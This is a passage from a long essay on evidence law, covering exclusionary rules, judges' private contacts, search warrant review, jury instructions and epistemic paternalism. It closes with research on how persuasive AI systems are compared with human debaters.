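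Existing alternatives don't do the first of those well. In 2014 Joanna Schwartz reported that, in civil rights cases against police in 44 large jurisdictions, officers had personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money plaintiffs received. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. The public therefore pays for damages as well, though the money at least goes to people whom the police have harmed.

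Suppression may influence police departments more than individual officers. New York's deputy police commissioner, Leonard Reisman, said in the 1960s that officers hadn't bothered to get warrants before *Mapp* because the courts admitted the evidence anyway. In 1987 Myron Orfield published interviews with 26 Chicago narcotics officers, who said that losing evidence had taught them the law and that the department had changed its procedures. Their answers may flatter themselves and the department, but a prosecutor who refuses weak cases gives a department a practical reason to train its officers, regardless of who would pay a fine for an illegal search.

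Donald Dripps suggested in 2001 that judges should suppress illegally obtained evidence unless the police department pays damages set by the court. The department would have to decide whether the conviction was worth the money, and if it paid, the prosecutor could use the evidence. Courts would exclude reliable evidence less often, and the cost would fall on the organisation that trains the officers. However, a rich department could keep breaking the rules and pay the damages, and the proposal would deter violations only if judges set the damages high enough.

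### Repairs and settlement offers

Courts sometimes exclude evidence to encourage good conduct rather than to discourage bad conduct. Suppose a customer falls on a worn step in a shop, and the owner replaces it the next day. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the customer from using the repair to prove that the owner was negligent. The repair is only modest evidence of negligence, since careful owners also make repairs after accidents, but the drafters mainly wanted to keep owners from leaving a step dangerous for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. The customer may still use the repair for another purpose, such as proving that the owner controlled the step, if the owner denies it.

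Rule 408 similarly bars a party from using settlement offers, or statements made while negotiating, to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. An offer can be weak evidence of fault. If the owner thinks he has a 10 percent chance of losing a $100,000 claim and a trial would cost him $15,000, he expects to lose $25,000 by fighting. He should be glad to settle for $20,000 even though he thinks he will probably win. A juror who heard about the offer might take it as an admission.

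Like the suppression rule, these rules have the judge refuse relevant information to affect what people do before any trial. They depend on people knowing the rule, as does Sanchirico's argument about old convictions. Lawyers usually write settlement offers, so the people making them plausibly know the rule. A shopkeeper may never have heard of Rule 407, and has a good reason to fix the step anyway, since another customer could fall. The drafters offered no data showing that Rule 407 leads to more repairs.

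The rules also differ in how much evidence courts lose because of them. Rule 408 mostly excludes frank settlement offers that lawyers would not have written if courts admitted them. Rule 407 generally bars using later repairs to prove fault, such as a new step installed after a customer is injured. The owner would probably have installed the step without the rule, so the customer loses whatever it could have shown. In an illegal search, the cocaine was in the kitchen before the police arrived, so suppressing it deprives the court of evidence unless police who obeyed the law would not have found it.

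## Private contact with judges: refusing to hear one side alone

When a judge refuses to talk to one side alone, the objection is only to how the information would reach her. The information itself may be acceptable, whereas a court that suppresses cocaine or ignores a settlement offer is refusing the information. Suppose a landlord's lawyer telephones the judge before an eviction hearing to say that the tenant hasn't paid rent for six months. If he said this in court, the tenant could produce receipts or explain that she spent the money on repairing the boiler. Because he says it by telephone, she can't answer, and she may never learn why the judge seemed impatient with her.

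### Hearing the other side

Most American states base their rules for judges on the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct. Under Rule 2.9, a judge may not start, allow or consider a communication about a pending case outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers. The rule applies to communications with friends, reporters and experts as well as with the parties.

The rule has exceptions. A judge may speak to one side about scheduling or an emergency if this gives that side no advantage and she promptly tells the other side. She may consult her staff and other judges, as long as she avoids learning facts outside the record and makes the decision herself. She may also get written advice from a disinterested expert on the law, but she must first tell the parties whom she will ask and about what, and then let them respond to the advice.

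Rule 2.9 also bars judges from investigating the facts themselves. According to the Judicial Conduct Reporter (2012), a comment added in 2007 extends this ban to information in every medium, including electronic. A judge who looks up the tenant online might find a different woman with the same name, and the tenant can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Fear of manipulation can't explain this part of the rule, because nobody is trying to influence the judge in such a search. Montana and North Dakota let judges seek general information about a specialised field, but not about how it applies to a specific case. A judge there could read about how boilers work, but could not ask an engineer whether this tenant's boiler was safe.

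The principle, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), is much older than the code. One of its best-known modern statements comes from *Kanda v Government of Malaya* (1962). Surinder Singh Kanda, a police inspector, was dismissed after a disciplinary hearing. The officer who heard the charges had received a report that severely criticised the inspector, and nobody had shown it to Kanda. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Malaya, held the dismissal void, partly for this reason. Lord Denning wrote that an adjudicator must not hear one side behind the other's back, and that courts should not ask whether doing so had caused harm, because "the risk of it is enough."

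Government agencies also decide cases, but their officials have to deal daily with the industries they regulate. Section 557(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1976, therefore has a narrower ban for formal agency hearings. An "interested person" outside the agency and an official who is likely to take part in the decision may not contact each other privately about the merits of the case. A person is "interested" if he has a greater stake in the case than the general public, even if he is not a party. He may still ask when the agency expects to decide.

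### Repairing the damage

Judges can't always prevent private contact. In 2017, judges of a federal appeals court received a flood of partisan emails while considering a presidential executive order. The court's technical staff built a filter, and its clerk told all the parties about the emails, according to *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017).

The first remedy is disclosure. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* require a judge who inadvertently receives such a message to tell the parties promptly what it contained. The National Center for State Courts' *Ex Parte Communications* summarises the case of a New York judge who failed to do so and received a public admonition in 2017. Two people had told him privately that a defendant had violated a protection order. He did not disclose their messages, but he repeated the accusation as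 fact at a pretrial conference and again when he accepted the defendant's guilty plea.

The next step is to put the contact on the record so the other side can reply. The U.S. Code requires agency officials to publish any prohibited letter and a memorandum of any prohibited conversation. Once the other side has had a chance to reply, a letter is much like any other argument in the case. The harm from a conversation is harder to undo because the memorandum depends on the official's memory and leaves out whatever the official didn't think important.

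If a reply can't fix the problem, the judge may have to leave the case. In 2004 a federal appeal court removed Judge Alfred Wolin from three large asbestos bankruptcies. He had spent many hours in private with advisers he had appointed, two of whom represented asbestos claimants in another bankruptcy that raised similar issues. The parties had no record of what the advisers had told him, so they could not answer it.

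An agency can also order a party who broke the rule to explain why it should not lose its claim. Congress expected agencies to do this rarely. But without some penalty, a party would risk little by contacting a decision-maker privately.

### The air traffic controllers' case

In August 1981 PATCO, an air traffic controllers' union, called an illegal strike, and the government fired some 11,000 of its members. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, a three-member agency, had to decide whether PATCO should lose its right to represent controllers. The D.C. Circuit's appeal judgment, *Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization v. Federal Labor Relations Authority* (1982), describes several private contacts before the agency decided.

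The Secretary of Transportation telephoned one member, Leon Applewhaite, to ask for a quick decision. Applewhaite interrupted and told him he would have to file a written motion. The aviation agency filed one that afternoon, PATCO opposed it, and the members cut one deadline from 25 days to 19. The court wasn't sure the call was proper, but it found no harm, because Applewhaite had turned a private request into one PATCO could answer.

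He was less careful a few weeks later, when Albert Shanker, the president of a teachers' union and an old friend, invited him to dinner without saying that he wanted to discuss the strike. Near the end of the evening, Shanker argued that taking away a union's recognition amounted to killing it. He had been making similar points on television and in newspaper columns, and PATCO had argued along the same lines at the agency's hearing. Applewhaite was free to consider the argument there, but he should not have listened to it over dinner.

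A colleague suspected that Shanker had threatened Applewhaite's career, and the colleague's lawyer went to the FBI. The court learned of the investigation the day before it was due to hear PATCO's appeal and ordered a special hearing. The judge who held it found that Shanker had made no threats or promises.

The D.C. Circuit called Shanker's behaviour unacceptable and said that Applewhite should have ended the discussion, but it let the agency's decision against PATCO stand. It held that private contact makes a decision voidable, not automatically void. The court considered how serious the contact was, whether it might have influenced the result, whether the person who made it benefited, whether the other side lost the chance to reply, and whether a new hearing would serve any purpose. Shanker's side had lost, its opponents had already answered his argument, and nobody claimed that the dinner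 had changed the outcome.

Applewhaite's final vote made the question of influence easy. On the afternoon before the dinner, he had favoured revoking PATCO's recognition for one to three years. Afterwards he spent more than two weeks looking for a compromise with the member who wanted only a suspension, and then he voted for revocation. If he had voted for suspension, the evidence would not have shown whether Shanker had swayed him or he had simply thought harder about the case. Under Lord Denning's approach, the court would not have had to decide which, but the agency would have had to rehear a case that PATCO was almost certain to lose again.

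### Outside contact with jurors

In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), someone told a juror in a tax-evasion trial that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated while the trial continued. The defence learned of the incident from a newspaper after the jury had convicted Remmer. The Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about the case is presumptively prejudicial, and that the government must show, at a hearing in which the defence takes part, that the contact was harmless. Two years later, the Court ordered a new trial.

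This approach falls between the other two, since a court presumes harm but lets the government disprove it. The burden of proof matters a great deal because Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) lets jurors testify about whether an outside influence reached them, but not whether it affected their votes, so neither side can get direct evidence of its effect. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), a juror had applied for a job with the prosecutor's office during the trial. The Supreme Court treated a hearing where the defendant could try to prove bias as a sufficient remedy. Appeal courts have since disagreed about how much of the presumption survives.

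### Hearing one side on purpose

Sometimes a court has to act before it can hear both sides. A woman seeking protection from a violent husband may be in more danger once he knows about her request. Under Rule 65 of the federal civil rules, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice if sworn facts clearly show immediate and irreparable harm. The applicant's lawyer must explain why the other side should not receive notice. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it sooner. The bar association's ethics rules also require a lawyer who appears alone to tell the judge the material facts that hurt his client.

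Search warrants have weaker safeguards. An officer swears to facts that are supposed to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. The suspect can't take part because he could destroy the evidence. He may challenge the warrant later if prosecutors charge him, but by then the police have searched his home.

Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge opens an application and when she decides it. In *Unwarranted Warrants*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records to study 33,465 applications made between March 2017 and January 2020.

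| Outcome | Applications | Median review | Mean review, without extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s | 6 min 47 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s | 20 min 51 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s | 38 min 4 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 3 s |

Judges approved 93 percent of warrant applications at the first attempt and 98 percent in the end, excluding those that were withdrawn. More than one review in ten took a minute or less. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, although the officer's statement ran to nearly 2,700 words. Reading it all in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute, compared with about 240 for a typical adult. In another case, a judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant that allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without identifying the owner.

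The Utah courts dispute the findings. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they complain of inaccurate data and say that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. If that average is a mean, it should be compared with the study's mean of nine minutes, not its median of three. A few long reviews can raise the mean to 12 minutes even if half take three minutes or less, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

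Fast reviews also date back decades. In a study published in 1985, Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

### What approval rates can show

Whether a 98 percent approval rate is too high depends on how many applications deserved approval. If a judge approves 980 of 1,000 applications and 980 met the standard, she may have made no mistakes. If only 900 met it, she wrongly approved at least 80. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many Utah applications met the standard.

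Most warrant applications probably meet the probable cause standard, because the standard is low, officers learn what judges accept, and a prosecutor sometimes checks the application first. A judge who would refuse a bad application might therefore rarely see one. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found only a few with very weak grounds. That suggests most approvals were justified, though the suspects had no chance to point out anything the officers had left out.

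Differences between judges are better evidence of error. In the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80 percent. If they received similar applications, some must have applied the standard wrongly. The applications may have differed, since Utah officers told the researchers that they sometimes held one back until a more favourable judge came on duty. But if officers save weak applications for lenient judges, those judges' approval rates should be lower than they would be with ordinary applications, so the true difference in strictness is larger than it looks.

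This evidence does not isolate the effect of hearing only one side, because suspects never take part in Utah's warrant reviews. Judges may also have been tired, busy or too trusting of officers they knew. They rarely learn whether a search found anything, so they have little chance to correct their judgment.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance in the United States, allows a partial comparison because Congress later provided for someone besides the government to speak at some of its hearings. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 government applications and refused 11. These figures make it look more compliant than it was, because its staff review drafts and the government often changes or withdraws an application before the judge rules. In 2013 the court's presiding judge reported that over three months, its questions had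 led to substantive changes in 24 percent of applications. The federal courts later began publishing fuller figures, which show that in 2016 the court and its judges received 1,752 applications, denied nine, denied 26 in part and modified 339.

Since 2015, the surveillance court has had a panel of outside advocates with security clearances, and it must normally appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. In 2018, after hearing from such advocates, a judge held that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate, partly because agents didn't have to record their reasons. A review court upheld part of his ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The judge might have reached the same conclusion without the advocates, but they gave him the opposing arguments.

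They seldom take part in ordinary applications to watch a particular person, where the judge depends on the government for the facts. Judges approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, including facts that pointed towards Page's innocence. The department later reviewed 29 other applications and reported only two material errors, neither of which it thought invalidated the surveillance, so Page's case may have been unusually bad. But the inspector general found the errors in Page's case because he could see the FBI's files. An advocate who knew only what the government had told the court might not have found them either.

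### Judges and jurors who ask chatbots

A judge can now get a private argument about a case by asking a chatbot, without anyone contacting her. Most official guidance does not treat this as private contact or forbidden research. The English judiciary's guidance, updated in October 2025, warns judges that chatbots are a poor way to find new information they can't verify, and that anything they type into a public chatbot may become public. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 allows the use of AI but cautions judges against delegating decisions to it. These documents mainly address accuracy, confidentiality and responsibility for the ruling.

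*Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, which five American judges and the researcher Maura Grossman published in February 2025, comes closer to the reasoning behind Rule 2.9. It warns that judges who get information or advice from AI risk relying on outside influences that the parties have had no chance to rebut. The concern applies even if the chatbot has no stake in the case, just as the ban on judges' own research applies to a neutral encyclopedia.

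Existing rules suggest that whether a judge may privately consult a chatbot should depend on what the judge asks. Asking it to find precedents is much like asking a law clerk. Asking which side should win is closer to consulting an outside expert, which a judge may do only after telling the parties. Asking whether a tenant's boiler was dangerous is factual research, which Rule 2.9 forbids.

A judge's use of ChatGPT in *Ross v. United States*, which the District of Columbia's highest court decided in February 2025, was harder to classify. The majority overturned a woman's conviction for animal cruelty because the prosecution hadn't proved that her dog suffered when she left it in a car on a very hot day. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought it was common knowledge that such heat harms dogs. He asked ChatGPT and included its answer, which supported his view, in his dissent. Judges may rely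 on common knowledge, but his question included the temperature and the time the dog had spent in the car, so it also invited an opinion on the facts of the case. Publishing the exchange let readers check it, though the parties could not respond before the court ruled.

A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, took a more cautious approach the same year. He said in his decision that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents the parties had already filed, and that he had not used it for legal research. A summary can still leave out something important, but it should not introduce facts that neither side has seen.

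Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. The lawyers could find these errors because they appeared in published rulings. If a chatbot had merely persuaded a judge that a witness was lying, the lawyers would have had no such chance.

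The rule for jurors is clearer. Federal model instructions forbid them to research a case on the internet or with electronic devices, which would cover asking a chatbot. In 2009 a federal judge in Florida declared a mistrial eight weeks into a drug case because nine jurors had searched for information online. A chatbot could do more damage than a search engine, since a juror can tell it his doubts and get an answer to each. But if he saved the conversation, the judge and both sides could read exactly what it told him. They had no such record of what the man who approached the juror in Remmer's trial said.

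## Who does the filtering, and by what right

A juror who questions a chatbot at home bypasses the procedures that courts use to control what he hears. Most of those procedures happen out of the jury's sight. Usually a judge filters the evidence and jurors decide the verdict, but in many trials one person does both. Either way, somebody has decided that another adult should make an important decision without relevant information, and that choice needs to be justified.

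### How courts keep evidence from a jury

Suppose a prosecutor plans to tell jurors that Tom has two earlier burglary convictions. Tom's lawyer can file a motion in limine, which asks the judge to rule on evidence before the trial. Both sides argue the point without a jury. Under Federal Rule 104, the only evidence rules the judge must follow at this stage are those on privilege, so she may read hearsay to decide whether the jury should hear it. If she excludes the convictions, the jurors won't know that anyone argued about them.

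When a lawyer objects to a question during the trial, the judge may rule at once, talk to the lawyers quietly at the bench or send the jury out. Under Rule 103, a lawyer who doesn't object in time generally loses the point on appeal. If the judge excludes evidence, the lawyer who offered it must usually make an "offer of proof", which puts on the record what the evidence would have shown. Many lawyers hesitate to object in front of jurors, but *Calls for Speculation* (2019), a study of how objections influence jurors, argues that they should worry less.

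If a witness blurts out that Tom is a burglar, his lawyer can ask the judge to tell the jurors to disregard it. The lawyer can also ask for a mistrial, which ends the trial and usually means starting again with a new jury. Judges are reluctant to grant one because of the cost.

Courts try to block evidence in advance because people have trouble disregarding what they have already heard, as Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) conclude in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* That conclusion rests mainly on earlier research. In their own larger experiment, 624 mock jurors read about a killing in a bar. Those who learned of the defendant's old conviction, with no objection from his lawyer, convicted about as often as those who never learned of it. Since learning of the conviction caused no clear bias that an instruction could remove, the experiment provides little evidence about whether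 instructions work.

In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), Sklansky argues that a judge's evidentiary instructions to the jury probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. He thinks lawyers who dismiss instructions as useless, while relying on them every day, have avoided finding out when instructions fail. The effect of an instruction seems to depend partly on the reason the judge gives. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors convicted less often when told that a wiretap was inadmissible because it was unreliable than when told that the police had obtained it illegally. If real jurors respond the same way, instructions are a better remedy for unreliable evidence than for illegally obtained evidence.

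Appeal courts regularly uphold convictions on the assumption that instructions to disregard evidence work, but they have also taken the opposite view. Sandberg and colleagues describe the case of John Poole, who received a life sentence in Michigan at 18. His lawyer said nothing when the jury heard that Poole's uncle had implicated him. An appeal court excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the remark would probably have drawn attention to it.

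### When the judge also decides the case

Blocking evidence in advance works because the judge who hears it doesn't decide the verdict. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the US Supreme Court made this division a constitutional requirement for disputed confessions. New York had let one jury decide both whether a confession was voluntary and whether the defendant was guilty. The jurors were supposed to ignore the confession if they found it involuntary. The Court doubted that jurors who believed a confession could ignore it, and held that voluntariness must be settled before the confession reaches the jury that decides guilt.

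In a bench trial, the judge who excludes Tom's convictions also decides whether he is guilty. Appeal courts presume that she ignores what she excluded, as the Supreme Court said in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981). Many judges also apply the evidence rules more loosely when they sit alone, because they trust a professional to weigh doubtful evidence.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested that trust in experiments with judges. Inadmissible information influenced the judges' decisions, even when they had ruled it out themselves. The information that influenced them included settlement demands, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and facts the government had promised not to use at sentencing.

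But the judges did ignore information that officials had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They could also decide whether police had good enough grounds for a search without being swayed by what the search had found. Judges often rule on police conduct, so practice may explain this, though they also often deal with privileged information and settlement talks, which they failed to ignore. The experiments show that judges' training doesn't reliably protect them from being swayed, but not that judges are worse than jurors.

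Damaška argued that exclusion often accomplishes little in bench trials, since a judge has to look at evidence to decide whether she should see it. Risinger (2010), in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion, and Evidentiary Reform*, replies that she can sometimes tell that evidence is excluded without examining its contents. If a rule barred written evidence, for example, she could put a letter away unopened. A rule that excludes information by its source or form can therefore protect someone who decides alone. The ban on private contact is largely a rule of this kind, because a judge who recognises the landlord's lawyer on the telephone can hang up before he mentions the rent. Rule 403 can't protect her in this way, because she has to examine an item to weigh its value against its danger.

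Many civil-law countries, whose legal systems come from continental Europe, combine the two roles on purpose. In Germany, the judges have usually read the investigation file before the trial, and the same court has normally already decided that the evidence justifies holding one. An appeal court can check that the judges' written reasons don't rely on an excluded item, but it can't check what convinced them. In experiments by the German legal scholar Bernd Schünemann, judges who had read an incriminating file convicted more readily than judges who followed the same simulated trial without it. The file therefore influenced the judges even after they had heard the trial, though some of that influence may have been justified, since a file can contain good evidence.

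In France's assize courts, which try serious crimes, the presiding judge has read the case file, while the jurors normally rely on what they hear at the trial. The judge then deliberates and votes with the jurors, so what she has read can still reach them.

Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure separated sorting the evidence from deciding the case without relying on a jury. The prosecutor keeps the full investigation file, and the trial judge receives a much thinner one. Constitutional Court rulings in 1992 weakened the scheme by letting trial courts use more statements from the investigation, and a constitutional amendment in 1999 strengthened it again. The Italian system shows that a professional judge can also decide without seeing everything, if someone else sorts the material first.

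### Jurors who guess what is missing

Jurors may think about a subject even if nobody mentions it at trial. For *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), Shari Seidman Diamond and Neil Vidmar studied videotapes of 40 Arizona civil juries deliberating. Courts generally try to keep insurance out of a trial because it has nothing to do with who was at fault, but jurors brought it up in more than four in five cases.

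*Provisional Assumptions* (2022) describes how such talk can affect a case. In 1987 Steve Terry used a pole to reach for a ball in a tree, hit a badly installed power line and was severely injured. A jury awarded him more than $5 million. A witness had mentioned in passing that the electricity company was insured, and one juror reportedly said that its insurer wouldn't miss the money. But the jurors might have guessed that a utility had insurance even if the witness hadn't mentioned it.

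The article proposes telling jurors what to assume instead of what to ignore. In two online experiments, some mock jurors were told to assume that neither side had insurance, and others were told not to consider insurance. Those told what to assume were less interested in the plaintiff's insurance and may have awarded less. The method seems promising because jurors don't have to guess who is insured. But it may not be neutral, since jurors who think a defendant must pay out of his own pocket may award too little.

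*Do Exclusionary Rules Convict the Innocent?* (McAdams, Dharmapala and Garoupa, 2014) models how jurors in criminal trials respond to knowing that courts exclude evidence. A juror who sees a weak case may suppose that the prosecutor had stronger evidence and a judge suppressed it. A suppression rule can therefore hurt an innocent defendant even if the judge suppressed nothing in that case. In the model, the effect on convictions depends on how rational jurors are and on what motivates the prosecutor.

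Suppose the evidence at a certain kind of trial makes guilt 70 percent likely when nothing is hidden, and judges suppress conclusive proof of guilt in 5 of every 100 such trials. A juror who knows this should put the probability of guilt at only 71.5 percent. A juror who mistakenly believes judges suppress such proof in 75 of every 100 trials will put it at 92.5 percent. If he needs to be 90 percent sure to convict, he will convict all 100 defendants, 28 or 29 of whom will be innocent.

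Simple Justice, a blog by a criminal defence lawyer, accepts that jurors sometimes invent hidden evidence but says that judges rarely suppress anything. It suggests telling jurors that nobody is hiding terrible evidence from them, but doubts they would listen. That statement would be false in cases where a judge had suppressed something. A judge could truthfully tell jurors how rarely suppression happens, which would correct the juror in the example if he believed the judge.

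*How does knowledge of detainment affect juror reasoning?* tested whether people draw inferences from officials' decisions. Participants read about a defendant who either had or had not been detained before trial. Detention affected their verdicts when nobody explained it, but had little or no effect when they learned that a rigid rule always required it for that class of crime. They seem to have reasoned that an official with a choice must have known something, such as the defendant's criminal history. If jurors think about evidence in the same way, a fixed rule of exclusion should make them less suspicious than a judge's decision to exclude a particular item, as long as they know the rule is fixed.

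### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

Larry Laudan, who doubted that hearing about past crimes does defendants much harm, criticised exclusion more generally in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006). He starts from the premise that a criminal trial exists mainly to find the truth, and objects to rules that get in the way. He thinks courts should protect innocent defendants through the standard of proof, since a society that fears wrongful convictions can demand more certainty before a jury convicts. Hiding good evidence protects guilty defendants as well, and nobody knows by how much.

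Other critics accept that a judge may exclude a particular item as unreliable, but object to lawmakers excluding a whole category in advance. Frederick Schauer's reply, *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008), compares evidence rules with rule consequentialism, the moral theory that people should follow the rules that lead to the best results overall, even when breaking one would do more good on a particular occasion. A ban on hearsay can therefore be reasonable even though some hearsay is reliable. A particular ban is reasonable if judges' mistakes would do more harm without it.

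In the invented figures used earlier to compare blanket exclusion with free admission, always excluding the item led to wrong decisions 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.5 percent when the judge chose correctly in every case whether to admit it. A judge who is equally accurate in strong and weak cases does better than the blanket rule only if she chooses correctly more than about 73 percent of the time. If she tossed a coin, about 30 percent of decisions would be wrong. Wrongly admitting the item also does nearly three times as much harm in these figures as wrongly excluding it, so a judge who is unsure should lean towards exclusion.

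The right choice in those figures depends on how strong the other evidence is, as in Lester and colleagues' model. A judge who rules before the trial protects the jury most but knows least about that evidence. If she waits, a lawyer may mention the item in his opening statement.

Discretion also lets each side try to persuade the judge that its case is special, whereas a fixed rule lets her refuse to hear the argument. But lawmakers can be persuaded too, and the 29 exceptions to the hearsay rule show how much exceptions can weaken a general ban.

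Better evidence about jurors would help to settle the dispute. Risinger discusses an article in which Ronald Allen and Brian Leiter argue that rule-makers should ask whether a rule helps fact-finders, given their limitations, to discover the truth, and must also allow for the limitations of judges. Allen and Leiter looked at areas such as character evidence but proposed no reforms, because they doubted that experiments predict what happens in real trials. Risinger thinks they ask for too much certainty, which in practice means keeping the existing rules. He would combine research with common sense, although the people who wrote those rules also thought they were using common sense.

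### Epistemic paternalism

In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed what he called epistemic paternalism, which is controlling what people hear to make their beliefs more accurate, instead of letting them judge the information for themselves. The rules of evidence were one of his main examples. He argued that a person should use all the evidence she has, but that other people don't therefore have to give her all the evidence they have.

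"Paternalism" is an awkward word for limits on what jurors hear. A paternalist usually restricts people for their own good, as when a government bans a dangerous drug, but a wrongful conviction sends the defendant to prison, not the jurors. Because the defendant has a claim to an accurate verdict, limiting what jurors hear is easier to justify than limiting what citizens may read. Jurors can also read whatever they like about the case after the trial.

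Goldman thinks the justification for such control depends on its results, and therefore partly on who exercises it and by what standard. Many judges in the studies of expert evidence could not tell sound science from flawed science, and on his view such judges would have a weak claim to screen it. But a judge is badly placed to measure how well her own screening works, so someone outside the courtroom has to apply his test.

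Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave a fuller defence in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that people are biased and tend to think themselves less biased than they are, so they can't be relied on to correct their own mistakes. He would permit interference if the evidence makes it very likely that everyone it affects will be better off in their beliefs, and if moral and other considerations don't count against it. Many exclusionary rules would be hard to justify by this standard. Mock jurors discount hearsay, for example, so a court couldn't easily show that every juror benefits from not hearing it. Wistrich and colleagues' results suggest that judges can also be biased without noticing it, so the argument for controlling what jurors hear also applies to judges.

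The British philosopher Duncan Pritchard also sees paternalism in rules that withhold evidence because the legal system doesn't trust jurors to evaluate it. He explains some rules that make verdicts less accurate as safeguards against convicting innocent people, but acknowledges that they can lead to very low conviction rates for some crimes and leave victims without justice. Such a rule deliberately accepts more mistaken acquittals to avoid mistaken convictions, so measuring accuracy can't tell us whether it goes too far. Judges have no special expertise in deciding how many mistaken acquittals are worth accepting to avoid one mistaken conviction. That choice seems better suited to a legislature, and Laudan would have it made openly, in the standard of proof.

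Excluding reliable evidence, such as cocaine, to discipline the police isn't paternalism, because nobody claims the exclusion helps jurors reach the truth. Some critics object that the practice uses jurors as instruments, since they are responsible for a verdict they might have rejected had they known everything. Telling jurors in advance that courts sometimes withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to its reliability would make the practice more honest, but it might encourage the guessing that McAdams and colleagues describe.

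### Checks on the gatekeeper

Trials have a safeguard that ordinary censorship lacks. When a judge excludes Tom's convictions, the prosecutor knows exactly what the jurors won't hear and has every reason to argue that they should hear it, whereas readers of a censored book may not know that anything is missing. This safeguard fails if one side is absent, as in an application for a search warrant, or if its lawyer stays silent, as Poole's did.

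A higher court can use the record to check the ruling. It can see from an offer of proof what evidence the jurors did not hear, and it can test the judge's reasoning if she explains her decision. If she says only "sustained", the higher court has to guess whether she weighed the right things.

Appeals over evidence seldom change the outcome. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count by Margaret Berger for 1990, when federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year. Appeal courts reversed only 30 verdicts because of mistakes about evidence, 16 for wrongly admitting it and 14 for wrongly excluding it. Judges may have made more mistakes than that, because many losing parties don't appeal, appeal courts defer to the trial judge and overlook errors they consider harmless, and a prosecutor can't appeal against an acquittal. But the 14 reversals for wrongful exclusion show that appeal courts sometimes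 correct judges for withholding too much.

These checks mostly catch judges who misapply a rule, so a bad rule that every judge applies correctly will stay in place. Public rule-making gives outsiders a chance to object to the rule itself, as lawyers did with the proposals on past convictions and machine evidence. But commenters still have little data on how excluding evidence affects verdicts. Judges could help by recording what they exclude and why, in a form researchers can count, much as Bentham wanted courts to track the suspicious evidence they admitted.

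## How persuasive AI systems are, and what rules for AI advocates have achieved

Courts protect jurors from skilled advocates and from evidence the jurors might misread. People who listen to AI systems need similar protection only if those systems can change their minds and lead them into mistakes. Researchers have measured how far AI systems shift people's opinions much better than they have measured whether those shifts leave people further from the truth.

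### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading AI systems, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

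The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a knockout tournament among 1,154 such workers, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations.

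| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

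The AI systems were more persuasive largely because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A limit on length might therefore be a useful rule, and it is easier to enforce than a rule against misleading people. But even with both restrictions, the AI was as persuasive as the coached champions.

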